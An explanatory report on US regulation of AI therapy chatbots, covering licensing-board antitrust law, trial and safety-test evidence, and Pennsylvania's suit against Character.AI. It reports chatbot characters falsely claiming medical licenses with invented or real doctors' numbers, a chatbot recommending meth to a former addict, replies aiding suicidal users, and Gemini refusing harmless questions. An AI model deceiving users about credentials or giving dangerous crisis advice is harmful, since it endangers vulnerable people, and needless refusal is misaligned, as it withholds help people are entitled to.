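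There seem to be no published figures from either state that compare complaints per client about listed and licensed therapists. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because people who choose a therapist without a license may be less likely to know that a board exists, and complaints about a therapist's skill are harder to judge when the state never set a training standard.

Colorado closed its list of registered psychotherapists to newcomers in 2020, after a periodic review of its mental-health boards, and let those already on it continue. The same law changed their title from "registered psychotherapist" back to "unlicensed psychotherapist". The change suggests people had worried that clients could easily take "registered" to mean the state had checked the therapist's training.

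Vermont kept its roster, which people working toward a license also use, and its 2026 AI law still allows rostered therapists to provide services that software companies may not. Colorado's AI law applies to everyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy, including unlicensed psychotherapists, according to BillTrack50's summary of the original bill. A person who never had to earn a degree in the field may therefore use an AI system in a live session, but the system may not work alone, however well it performs in tests.

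A register of therapy chatbots would cost little to run. It would give an injured user the name of a responsible company and somewhere to complain, and a state could remove a product that proved dangerous. But companies would advertise that they were on it, so if the state had not tested the products, the register would need a plain name such as "unreviewed mental-health software".

### When a board becomes a cartel

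Antitrust law limits what boards can do to competitors. The leading case, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), began when nondentists started whitening teeth in malls and salons for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about injuries. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists. The dental practice act did not mention whitening, but the board sent at least 47 official letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and urged mall operators to remove them. Nondentists then stopped offering the service.

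The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the dental board with suppressing competition, and the Supreme Court sided with the FTC by 6 to 3. States are exempt from federal antitrust law. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates shares that exemption only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not work in the same market. The state did not supervise the dental board in this way.

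Within months, Teladoc, a company that connects patients with doctors by telephone and video, used the ruling in a suit against the Texas Medical Board. The board had adopted a rule that generally required a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing. A federal judge blocked the rule in May 2015 and later refused to dismiss the suit, finding that neither the courts nor the legislature supervised the board closely enough for it to qualify for the exemption. The board appealed but later withdrew the appeal. In 2017 the Texas legislature passed a law that allowed doctors to establish a relationship with a patient remotely, and Teladoc dropped its case.

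### If a board barred AI on its own authority

If Virginia's psychology board adopted a rule that any software offering therapy was practicing psychology without a license, the dental ruling would apply, because psychologists hold seven of the board's nine seats under the Code of Virginia's *Board of Psychology; membership*. A chatbot company could argue, as the Texas physicians did, that the practice act did not authorize the rule. It would have a fair case, because legislators wrote that act with people in mind.

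The company could also argue that a group of psychologists had agreed to shut out a cheaper competitor. The board's general power to regulate psychology might not count as a clear state policy against software. Even if it did, the board would lose its antitrust exemption unless an official from outside the profession had reviewed the rule.

If the board lost the exemption, the company would still have to show that the rule restrained competition unreasonably. But the board could not rely on its best argument, that therapy is too dangerous to leave to the market, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from the engineering profession in 1978. A court could block the rule, and the company could ask for three times its losses. In the dental case, the Court left open whether board members might owe damages personally and noted that states could promise to cover them, which members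 with private practices would probably want in writing.

A board can act in ways that carry less antitrust risk. It can ask a court to stop a particular company, since antitrust law does not normally punish a lawsuit brought in good faith, and the judge would make the decision. It can also submit a draft rule to an independent official with power to reject it. Maine's boards must get legislative approval for their AI rules, which may provide similar protection. A rule that only limits how license holders use AI is also less risky, because it does not keep rival companies out of the market.

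A statute avoids most of the antitrust danger. When a legislature bans AI therapy, the decision is the state's own, so nobody has to supervise it. Therapists' associations are free to lobby for the ban, even for entirely selfish reasons, because antitrust law protects requests to government. Illinois also gave enforcement to IDFPR, a state department whose head answers to the governor, rather than to a board of therapists. A statute can still fail on free-speech grounds, as the District of Columbia's license requirement did in Brokamp's case.

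### Do the bans protect jobs?

The antitrust exemption applies whether or not a ban is wise, so critics can accept that it covers the Illinois act and still argue that the act exists to protect therapists' incomes. Their best evidence is the state's announcement, which lists providers' jobs among the benefits. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported preserving jobs as one of the law's two aims.

Supporters have also objected to the low price of AI care. IDFPR quoted experts who told legislators at a 2024 hearing to be wary of the idea that AI could be "a cheaper alternative to expert medical care". Colorado House Democrats issued a statement criticizing AI models "claiming to offer low-cost care". A low price is a reason for concern only if the care is poor or the critic sells a more expensive alternative.

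The disputes over human practitioners make the charge of self-interest more plausible. Psychologists warned about counselors, and physicians warned about psychologists, and neither warning has held up well. But the counselors had degrees and accepted exams and discipline, and the prescribing psychologists accepted more training and supervision. Therapy chatbots have mostly reached the public without any of that, so past exaggeration about trained people is a poor reason to dismiss fears about untested software. Self-interested people can also be right about a danger. The Illinois announcement cited a news report of a therapy chatbot that advised a fictional former addict to take "a small hit of meth to get through this week", which would be dangerous advice regardless of who profited from a ban.

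The terms of the Illinois act offer evidence both for and against the view that it was written to protect therapists' incomes. It exempts clergy, peer supporters and self-help materials, all of which can be cheap substitutes for a therapist, and a law written only to protect incomes might not have exempted them. But it has no exception for a chatbot whose maker proves its safety to the FDA, which legislators would have had good reason to include if safety were their only concern. Therapists in areas with long waiting lists have little to fear from competition today, though that could change if insurers decided to pay for a chatbot before paying for a human therapist.

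Some states already have a way to examine claims like these. By 2011, 14 states had passed "sunrise" laws, which require a profession to justify regulation before it is licensed, according to Bergman. Under Florida's version, the state considers whether unregulated practice would cause substantial and recognizable harm, whether other means could protect the public, what the rules would cost consumers, and whether they would unreasonably restrict people's ability to find work. None of these criteria treats protecting existing practitioners' jobs as a benefit of regulation.

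A legislature could ask the same questions about a ban on AI therapy. Illinois would have a reasonable answer on harm, at least for products like the one that recommended meth. It would have more trouble showing that nothing milder would work, because no one seems to have compared how users have fared in Illinois and in Utah, which chose milder rules.

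## What trials and safety tests show about benefit and harm

Researchers have run dozens of randomized trials of mental-health chatbots, most of which measure whether users feel better after a few weeks. Other researchers have tested whether chatbots give dangerous replies to people in crisis. A legislature needs both kinds of evidence to judge whether a ban protects people or takes help away. It also needs to know what help those people would have without the chatbots.

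### Therabot and the waiting list

The first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth team had been developing since 2019. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults from across the United States who had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the app for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Everyone filled in standard symptom questionnaires after four and eight weeks.

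Symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The 51 percent figure overstates the app's effect because people on the waiting list also improved. After eight weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by about 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points without it, so roughly half of the improvement happened without the app. The remaining difference of about 3.7 points is still large for a treatment that costs little to deliver.

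People join trials when they feel bad, and many feel better a month later whatever they do. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list accounts for that recovery, but it can't show that the conversations caused the rest of the improvement. Therabot's users knew they had received the treatment, got regular prompts, and rated their own symptoms, so attention and hope may explain some of the difference. A waiting list can also make a treatment look better than it is, because people who expect help soon may put off looking for it elsewhere. When Furukawa and colleagues (2014) pooled trials of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) for depression, people on waiting lists improved less than people who got no treatment.

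Almost 75 percent of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy, and many such people would probably get no treatment without a chatbot. Comparing Therabot with no treatment is therefore relevant to legislatures. The trial does not show how a chatbot compares with a therapist. Jacobson called the results comparable to gold-standard cognitive therapy, but that comparison relies on other trials with other patients, because this trial had no group treated by therapists.

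The trial also tested Therabot only under human supervision. Researchers read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Heinz concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". The trial did not test the app without this supervision, so its results may not apply if a company sells it that way.

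### Newer trials of therapy chatbots

Trials published since then have often used tougher comparisons than a waiting list, and the benefits have mostly looked smaller.

| System | Participants | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or eating-disorder risk | Waiting list | 4 weeks, then follow-up at 8 | Better on all three conditions |
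| Kai | 977 distressed students in Israel | Group therapy; waiting list | 12 weeks, then follow-up 3 months later | Anxiety about 2 points lower than either, on a 21-point scale; depression clearly better only than the waiting list |
| ChatMind | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT; no intervention | 3 weeks | Better than no intervention on one of two depression scales; no difference from ChatGPT |
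| Limbic Care | 540 adults with raised anxiety or depression | Digital CBT workbooks | 6 weeks | Similar change in symptoms, more use |
| A maternal-health chatbot | 400 pregnant people and new parents from US minority groups | Monthly children's books | 12 months | No difference in anxiety or depression |

The Kai trial is the largest and most favorable of the newer trials. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, reported that 56.5 percent of Kai users who began with clinical-level anxiety dropped below the clinical threshold, compared with 10.4 percent in group therapy and 7.3 percent on the waiting list. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, an earlier article by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues on what appears to be the same trial, reported similar results among 995 students.

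Most of Kai's advantage on anxiety came from the other groups getting worse. The average score of Kai users fell from 7.2 to 6.3, while the scores of both comparison groups rose from about 7.5 to almost 8.7. The study began in April 2025, so its twelve weeks probably included Israel's war with Iran that June, when help by phone may have been more useful than a weekly meeting. Keeping people from getting worse during a war is useful, but the size of the benefit may not carry over to an ordinary semester. The investigators describe the trial as preregistered, but the registration is dated a month after data collection began.

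In the Kai trial, software screened messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student. The trial excluded people with current psychosis or acute suicidality and those already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*, the investigators thought the system's role was probably "as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

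Limbic Care's main advantage over the workbooks was higher engagement. According to the company's summary of the trial reported in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024), engagement was 2.4 times that of the workbooks and time spent was 3.8 times. Symptoms improved about equally in both groups, which weakens the common argument that people will recover with chatbots because they keep coming back. The result also suggests that a state worried about generative systems could promote workbooks without giving up much benefit over six weeks, at least among people willing to use them.

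The maternal-health trial ran for much longer than the others and found no benefit. Participants did not need to have any symptoms to enroll (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). Only about one woman in eight has depressive symptoms around pregnancy (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*), so most participants may have had little to improve. The result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots can't help depressed patients, though it is a good reason not to expect a general health chatbot to improve the mood of everyone who gets one.

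*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study by the product's developer, followed 299 American adults who used Ash, the wellness app that Hull defended before the FDA's advisers. Depression and anxiety scores fell sharply within ten weeks, and the drop in depression was larger than Therabot's advantage over its waiting list. But the Ash study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement the app caused. Hull and colleagues also classed 57 percent of users as not responding.

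Woebot's developers ran a better-designed trial, described in *Safety and User Experience*, that randomly assigned 160 people to either the scripted Woebot or a version with generative elements. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version. This design isolates what generative AI adds, but a two-week trial of 160 people is far too short and small to reveal an uncommon harm.

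### What the pooled results add

Researchers who pool trials express the benefit in standard deviations, conventionally calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Therabot's advantage for depression was between 0.8 and 0.9. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots, which found a much lower average advantage of 0.21 for depression. A stricter calculation could not rule out zero advantage. The advantage for anxiety was smaller and not statistically significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, only two had a low risk, and few followed users beyond three months or reported much about safety.

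*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a slightly higher pooled estimate earlier, at 0.30 across 14 trials and 6,314 people. That average is hard to interpret because the trials included an English-speaking course and a study in which ChatGPT helped explain knee surgery to patients. The paper's estimated range for the true effect in a new setting ran from considerable harm to very large benefit.

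Scripted chatbots have a somewhat more consistent record, but their results can't be assumed to apply to generative products. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found an advantage of 0.40 for depression and almost none for anxiety, but eight of the ten chatbots in their trials chose from prewritten replies. Among adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* reports a reliable benefit from chatbots that use prewritten replies and an uncertain one from generative systems.

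Results also depend on the comparison group. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that university students who used chatbots did better by about 0.4 than students who were put on a waiting list or given a leaflet-like substitute. Two small trials instead compared a modern chatbot with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions. The modern chatbot, which was also rule-based, showed no reliable advantage. Typing out a problem to something that answers may account for part of the benefit.

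Therapy chatbots probably give a small average benefit over no treatment for people with mild or moderate depression, and the evidence for anxiety is weaker. A complete ban would therefore deprive some people of help, but the evidence doesn't justify advertising a chatbot as equal to a therapist.

### Comparisons with human therapists

Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety, but the groups were large, with about 20 students to one psychologist, which is a fairly weak form of human help. On depression, the difference between Kai and the groups was too small to count under the study's threshold.

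Spytska (2025) randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones to either daily support from a chatbot called Friend or hour-long individual sessions with a therapist three times a week. Over eight weeks, anxiety fell by 30 to 35 percent with the chatbot and by 45 to 50 percent with the therapists. Few Americans could get three sessions a week, so the gap may be narrower in practice.

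In a study by the company Limbic, 227 people took part in live sessions with a standard language model, a model with Limbic's added software, or a licensed CBT therapist (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*). Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. They scored Limbic's system higher than the therapists, and 74 percent of its sessions scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of human sessions.

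This result is impressive as evidence of technique, though it comes from a company with a commercial interest, and it is weaker evidence of recovery. A rater reading a transcript can't tell whether the client slept better a month later, and therapists working by text lose the voice and facial expressions they normally rely on. The company also found that 52 percent of app users with the most exposure to its software recovered, compared with 33 percent of those with less. But those users were not randomly assigned, and people who are already getting better may find it easier to keep up a structured program.

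Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark reached a less favorable conclusion after having a language model conduct full CBT sessions. The model could manage a basic session but struggled to adapt to the individual, according to PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. Raters score adherence to a method more easily than judgment about when to depart from it, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

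### ChatGPT and companions in trials

Most people who confide in software use a general-purpose chatbot, but far fewer trials cover these than therapy apps. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to use a therapy app, ChatMind, and others to talk to ChatGPT as if it were an AI therapist. After three weeks, both groups had improved on one of the two depression scales by a little under half a standard deviation more than people who got nothing. Only 39 percent of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62 percent of the ChatGPT group.

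The trial was too small to show that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good, but it is directly relevant to bans such as Illinois's, which remove products like ChatMind and leave ChatGPT available. If ChatGPT helps as much, users lose little benefit from such a ban, but they also gain little protection unless ChatMind is more dangerous.

Ordinary emotional conversation with AI seems to do less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked for a month with AI that researchers had tuned to either seek or avoid a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional health. People assigned to emotional conversations ended up no better off than people who had a single session, while those who talked about politics improved slightly. This is the closest randomized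 evidence on companion chatbots, and it suggests a lack of benefit more than harm. But the participants were volunteers, so the results may not apply to the isolated teenagers legislators worry about.

In another four-week trial of 981 adults, Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, found that those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that using it made them lonely. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students wrote about twice as much to the chatbot as the least lonely and their anxiety improved more, but it is similarly unclear whether writing more caused the improvement.

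What users say about a chatbot can also mislead. Ninety-two percent of Kai users called it supportive and non-judgmental, though their average symptoms changed only slightly. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that in a trial of the wellbeing app Flourish, 58 percent of participants asked about their experience mentioned improved well-being without prompting. Such answers show that people like the product, but they don't establish that it treats depression.

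### Safety tests

One of three 2025 studies that shaped much of the argument for regulation came from a Stanford-led team, Moore and colleagues. They gave language models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions that reveal prejudice, such as whether the model would work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma toward alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than toward depression. The team also sent the models messages that signaled suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania. Human therapists responded appropriately 93 percent of the time, and the models did so less than 80 percent of the time. Therapy chatbots already on the market did so only about half the time. In one exchange, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, and a chatbot gave the height of one.

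Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the team put each question to each chatbot 100 times. None of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest. At the levels in between, the chatbots hardly distinguished one level of risk from another. Gemini avoided far more questions than the others, including some harmless ones. This lowers the risk of a harmful answer but also turns away people looking for basic facts, such as a worried parent.

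At Brown University, Iftikhar and colleagues asked trained peer counselors to hold counseling conversations with models instructed to use CBT, and licensed psychologists then reviewed transcripts. The study identified 15 ethical risks, including ignoring the client's circumstances, reinforcing false beliefs, feigning empathy and handling crises badly. It doesn't estimate how often these failures occur. A board could use the list to write test cases, but not to compare a chatbot with a therapist.

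All three studies used models that companies have since replaced. There seems to be no published rerun of any of them on the models people use in December 2026, so the percentages describe the past. Other tests from late 2025 suggest which way things were moving:

- OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 met its standard in 91 percent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the version released that August. The clinicians who helped to grade replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.
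- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, had tested the earlier GPT-5 with 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53 percent of the answers harmful, compared with 43 percent for the older GPT-4o.
- Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models responded appropriately to more than 98 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk. In long test conversations its two larger new models did so in 78 and 86 percent of cases, up from 56 percent for an earlier model.
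- Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, who posed as teenagers, found in November 2025 that the leading chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide fairly well but missed warning signs scattered through longer conversations.

Except for the advocacy group's result, which predates OpenAI's update, these tests suggest that models have improved most where the user states the danger plainly. They remain weak in conversations that develop slowly and in which the user never states the danger outright. A single-question test like RAND's cannot detect this weakness, so a regulator who relied on such tests would pass systems that still fail people.

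The tests differ from the trials in which systems they cover, and it is easy to apply them to the wrong one.

| Kind of system | Evidence that applies | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for clinicians | Almost none of the studies here | Trials of chatbots that clients use, which say nothing about AI-written notes |
| Scripted therapy chatbots | Pooled trials of chatbots with prepared replies | Tests of unpredictable replies from language models |
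| Generative therapy chatbots | Trials of the same product, with the same monitoring | Results for other products, or for a version with fewer safeguards |
| General-purpose chatbots | Safety tests of the current version; the ChatGPT group in the ChatMind trial | Therabot's results |
| Companion chatbots | The month-long relationship experiment; tests of characters that pose as therapists | Nearly all trials of treatment |

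Neither the Therabot trial nor the Stanford study safely generalizes to other AI therapy products, though companies that sell wellness apps built on language models often cite Therabot, and critics of all AI therapy often cite the Stanford figures. The Dartmouth team wrote Therabot's training set, and its staff corrected the chatbot's mistakes. The Stanford team tested scripted messages and never measured whether clients recovered.

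### Use and harm outside the trials

Many people use AI for mental-health advice or companionship. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 and found that 13 percent had used generative AI for mental-health advice, including 22 percent of those 18 or older. Of the users, 93 percent thought the advice was helpful. GAO reports a higher figure for the same ages, nearly a fifth, perhaps because of differences in timing or wording. Among adults, the share is about 16 percent. Companion use is much more common. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 72 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

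OpenAI published the best-known data on users in crisis. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares equaled about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. These totals are rough because, as OpenAI warned, such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

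These numbers don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who do. But the numbers do show how much the quality of the replies matters. A model that mishandled 9 percent of 1.2 million such conversations would give more than 100,000 people a bad answer each week. Nine percent is roughly the failure rate on OpenAI's test set, but the true rate is probably lower because OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty.

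Several families, including Adam Raine's, have reported deaths after long conversations with chatbots, and some have sued. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, wrote that evidence of suicides and psychosis was already emerging. Transcripts in these cases can show a system discussing suicide methods or discouraging a person from seeking help, which is strong evidence of a defect.

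Such cases still can't show how often chatbots cause harm. Families and reporters find only some of them, and nobody counts the people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend or a crisis line. The larger problem is that many users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year. A few dozen reported cases can't show whether the actual number is higher or lower.

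A review in npj Digital Medicine, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It found 119 papers on the mental-health harms of language-model chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. For made-up facts, bias and excessive agreement with the user, the reviewers wrote that both the rate and the effect on users remained unclear. Some clients of human therapists also get worse, but researchers have tried to measure how many. By common estimates, 5 to 10 percent of adult clients leave therapy worse than they came.

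### What help users would otherwise have had

Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. By one account, 47 percent of Americans live in shortage areas, which also suggests that providers are scarce, but this figure can mislead. Federal shortage designations often count only psychiatrists, so a county can qualify even if it has plenty of counselors. A county outside a shortage area may also have therapists who take no insurance.

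Long waits and high prices also keep people out of therapy. Kuta and colleagues cite average waits of more than three months, and research showing that only 23 percent of people with depression in rich countries get minimally adequate treatment. A therapy session in the United States often costs $100 to $200 without insurance, while ChatGPT has a free version. Kuta and colleagues also cite an estimate that 58 percent of people with clinical-level problems don't seek professional help, some because they see no need for it and some because they want to handle the problem alone. Training more therapists would do little for these people, and a chatbot may be the only thing resembling treatment that they would try.

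So a ban probably takes help away from some people. The number depends on how many users would otherwise have seen a therapist, and there is little evidence on that. Rousmaniere and colleagues (2025) surveyed 499 American adults who had a mental-health condition and had used a language model. Nearly half had used one for support, and most of these gave accessibility and affordability as reasons. That suggests many had trouble getting human care, but respondents to an online survey may differ from other users, and people often give convenient reasons for what they already do.

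Software can also bring people into care. Habicht and colleagues (2024) compared NHS talking-therapy services in England that used Limbic's intake chatbot, through which people could refer themselves, with similar services that did not. Referrals rose by 15 percent at the services with the chatbot and by 6 percent at the others. *Digital therapy may outperform referrals* (UCLA Fielding School of Public Health, 2026) reports that American students were far more likely to take up a digital CBT program with some human guidance than to follow a referral to ordinary services. Neither system was a stand-alone AI therapist.

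A chatbot that treats people could delay their care if users who feel somewhat better stop looking for a therapist. No study seems to have measured this delay. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a trial that asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, but the experience shifted preferences even among those who had not. This shift doesn't show that people put off therapy, but it is a reason to track their appointments.

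### A trial that would settle the matter

Legislatures need a trial that recruits people seeking help where it is scarce and randomly assigns them to a therapy chatbot, a leading general-purpose chatbot, weekly video sessions with a licensed therapist, or a list of local services, which is what most of them get now. Comparing the therapy chatbot with the list would show whether a ban takes help away. Comparing it with the general-purpose chatbot would show whether banning therapy chatbots makes people safer or only moves them to ChatGPT.

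The trial would have to test the chatbots as companies sell them. Researchers could not correct replies each day, as the Therabot team did, but they would need an emergency procedure and should record each use of it. They should keep each model's version fixed throughout the trial, or at least analyze the results by version. Because participants will know what they are getting, clinicians who don't know which group each person was in should rate symptoms. A year of follow-up would let researchers track relapses, and health records would show who went on to see a therapist and how soon.

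The main difficulty is sample size. To rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations between the chatbot and the therapist, about 300 people in each of those groups would have to complete the trial. Detecting harm takes many more people. If 1 percent of depressed people in the comparison group attempted suicide within a year, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is several times the size of any trial so far, and it would still be too few to reliably measure an effect on deaths, which are much rarer.

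No start-up will pay for such a trial, and one funded by a company would convince few of that company's critics. The federal government or a group of states could fund it, perhaps by charging the companies that want approval. To study deaths, researchers would have to compare the chat records of people who died with those of similar people who did not, and companies would have to share those records under strict privacy rules. Until then, legislatures have to weigh the small average benefit measured in trials against a rare harm that has not been measured.

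## Whether boards can enforce the rules against software companies

While legislatures wait for better evidence about benefit and harm, they depend on rules that work only if someone can enforce them against software companies. The clearest test so far comes from Pennsylvania, which has no law on AI in health care. Its licensing agency sued the company behind Character.AI under an ordinary statute against the unlicensed practice of medicine.

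### Pennsylvania's suit

Character.AI lets users design characters and publish them for other people to talk to. On May 1, 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State, acting for the State Board of Medicine, sued the site's owner, Character Technologies, in the Commonwealth Court (case 220 MD 2026). The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a single conversation. An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with a state email address, created a persona to chat through, and searched for "psychiatry". The investigator chose one of the many results, "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

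The investigator told Emilie about feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a British medical registration. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a license there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical license number in the state. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, but that figure doesn't show how many people used the character or how many believed it.

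Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practice medicine, purport to practice it, or present themselves as authorized to practice it. The department relies mainly on the last prohibition, arguing that the company broke the law by letting a character call itself a psychiatrist and give a false license number. A court could therefore rule for the state without deciding whether a conversation about depression is medicine. This makes the case easier to win, but a win would not reach a chatbot that claims no credentials, and neither does California's AB 489.

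The state does not have to show that the unlicensed practice injured anyone, as in California's case against Hageseth. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must forbid the practice until the offender gets a license, which a software company cannot do.

The petition asks the court to order the company to stop. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that it also wanted a preliminary injunction, which would bind the company while the case continued. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes in *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) that the state did not ask for damages. Seven months later, there seems to be no public report of a ruling.

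### The defense that characters are fiction

A Character.AI spokesperson called the characters "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and said every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*. Dechert, another law firm, says the company also argues that users who know a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

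Reliance matters a great deal when a user sues for fraud, but it should matter less here because the Medical Practice Act doesn't require the state to find a victim. A better defense is that a fictional doctor does not purport to practice medicine. The investigator also took part in the fiction by adopting a persona and choosing a character whose description made the user a patient.

The state's best answer is that the character was asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania. Whether someone holds a license in a state is a fact about the real world, and a person with real symptoms could have asked about it in the same words. The disclaimer told that person not to trust the character, but the character then claimed to have a license, which people use to decide whether to trust a doctor. The company could also raise a free-speech defense, but it would be weak against a false claim to a license.

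New York's legislature has considered removing the disclaimer defense. A chatbot bill, S7263A, passed the state Senate on May 26, 2026. Dechert reports that under the bill, operators could not escape liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day.

### Five other services

A month after Pennsylvania sued, a reporter for the news organization Spotlight PA tried the investigator's method on ten other popular companion and role-playing chatbots (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The reporter chose or created a doctor character on each, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five of the services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers.

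The five cases vary in severity. Talkie already offered a character called "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 1,300 followers. The character suggested depression as a possible cause of the symptoms and gave its license number as 12345. Replika's character at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a health care provider. It gave a false license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A regulator would have a good case against Talkie but a much harder one against Replika, because the only person Replika's character deceived was the reporter who had given it that instruction.

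Kindroid replied that a character set up as a physician invents a plausible license number in the same way that it would invent a patient's history. This is probably accurate, and it explains why the same fault appeared on five sites. But it is a poor excuse, because it means the company can predict the false claim. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed, so a developer can prevent it.

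The Pennsylvania television station WNEP reported that a chatbot gave it the license number of an actual doctor, according to a press roundup from the Shapiro Administration. A user who checked that number with the state would have found a real license, whereas checking a made-up number would have exposed it as fake.

The suit against Character.AI had some effect on Replika, which told Spotlight PA that it had taken measures to address "valid concerns" in the case but did not say what the measures were. The test shows that any such measures were incomplete.

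### How the bankruptcy affects the case

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, citing high costs and potential litigation liabilities. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers rather than collecting money. Pennsylvania seeks only an order to stop, so its suit should fit the exception.

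The sale of the platform is a bigger complication. The company has sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close it around the end of the month (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). If the sale closes, the company Pennsylvania sued will no longer run the website, and the state would probably have to bring the buyer into the case or start again.

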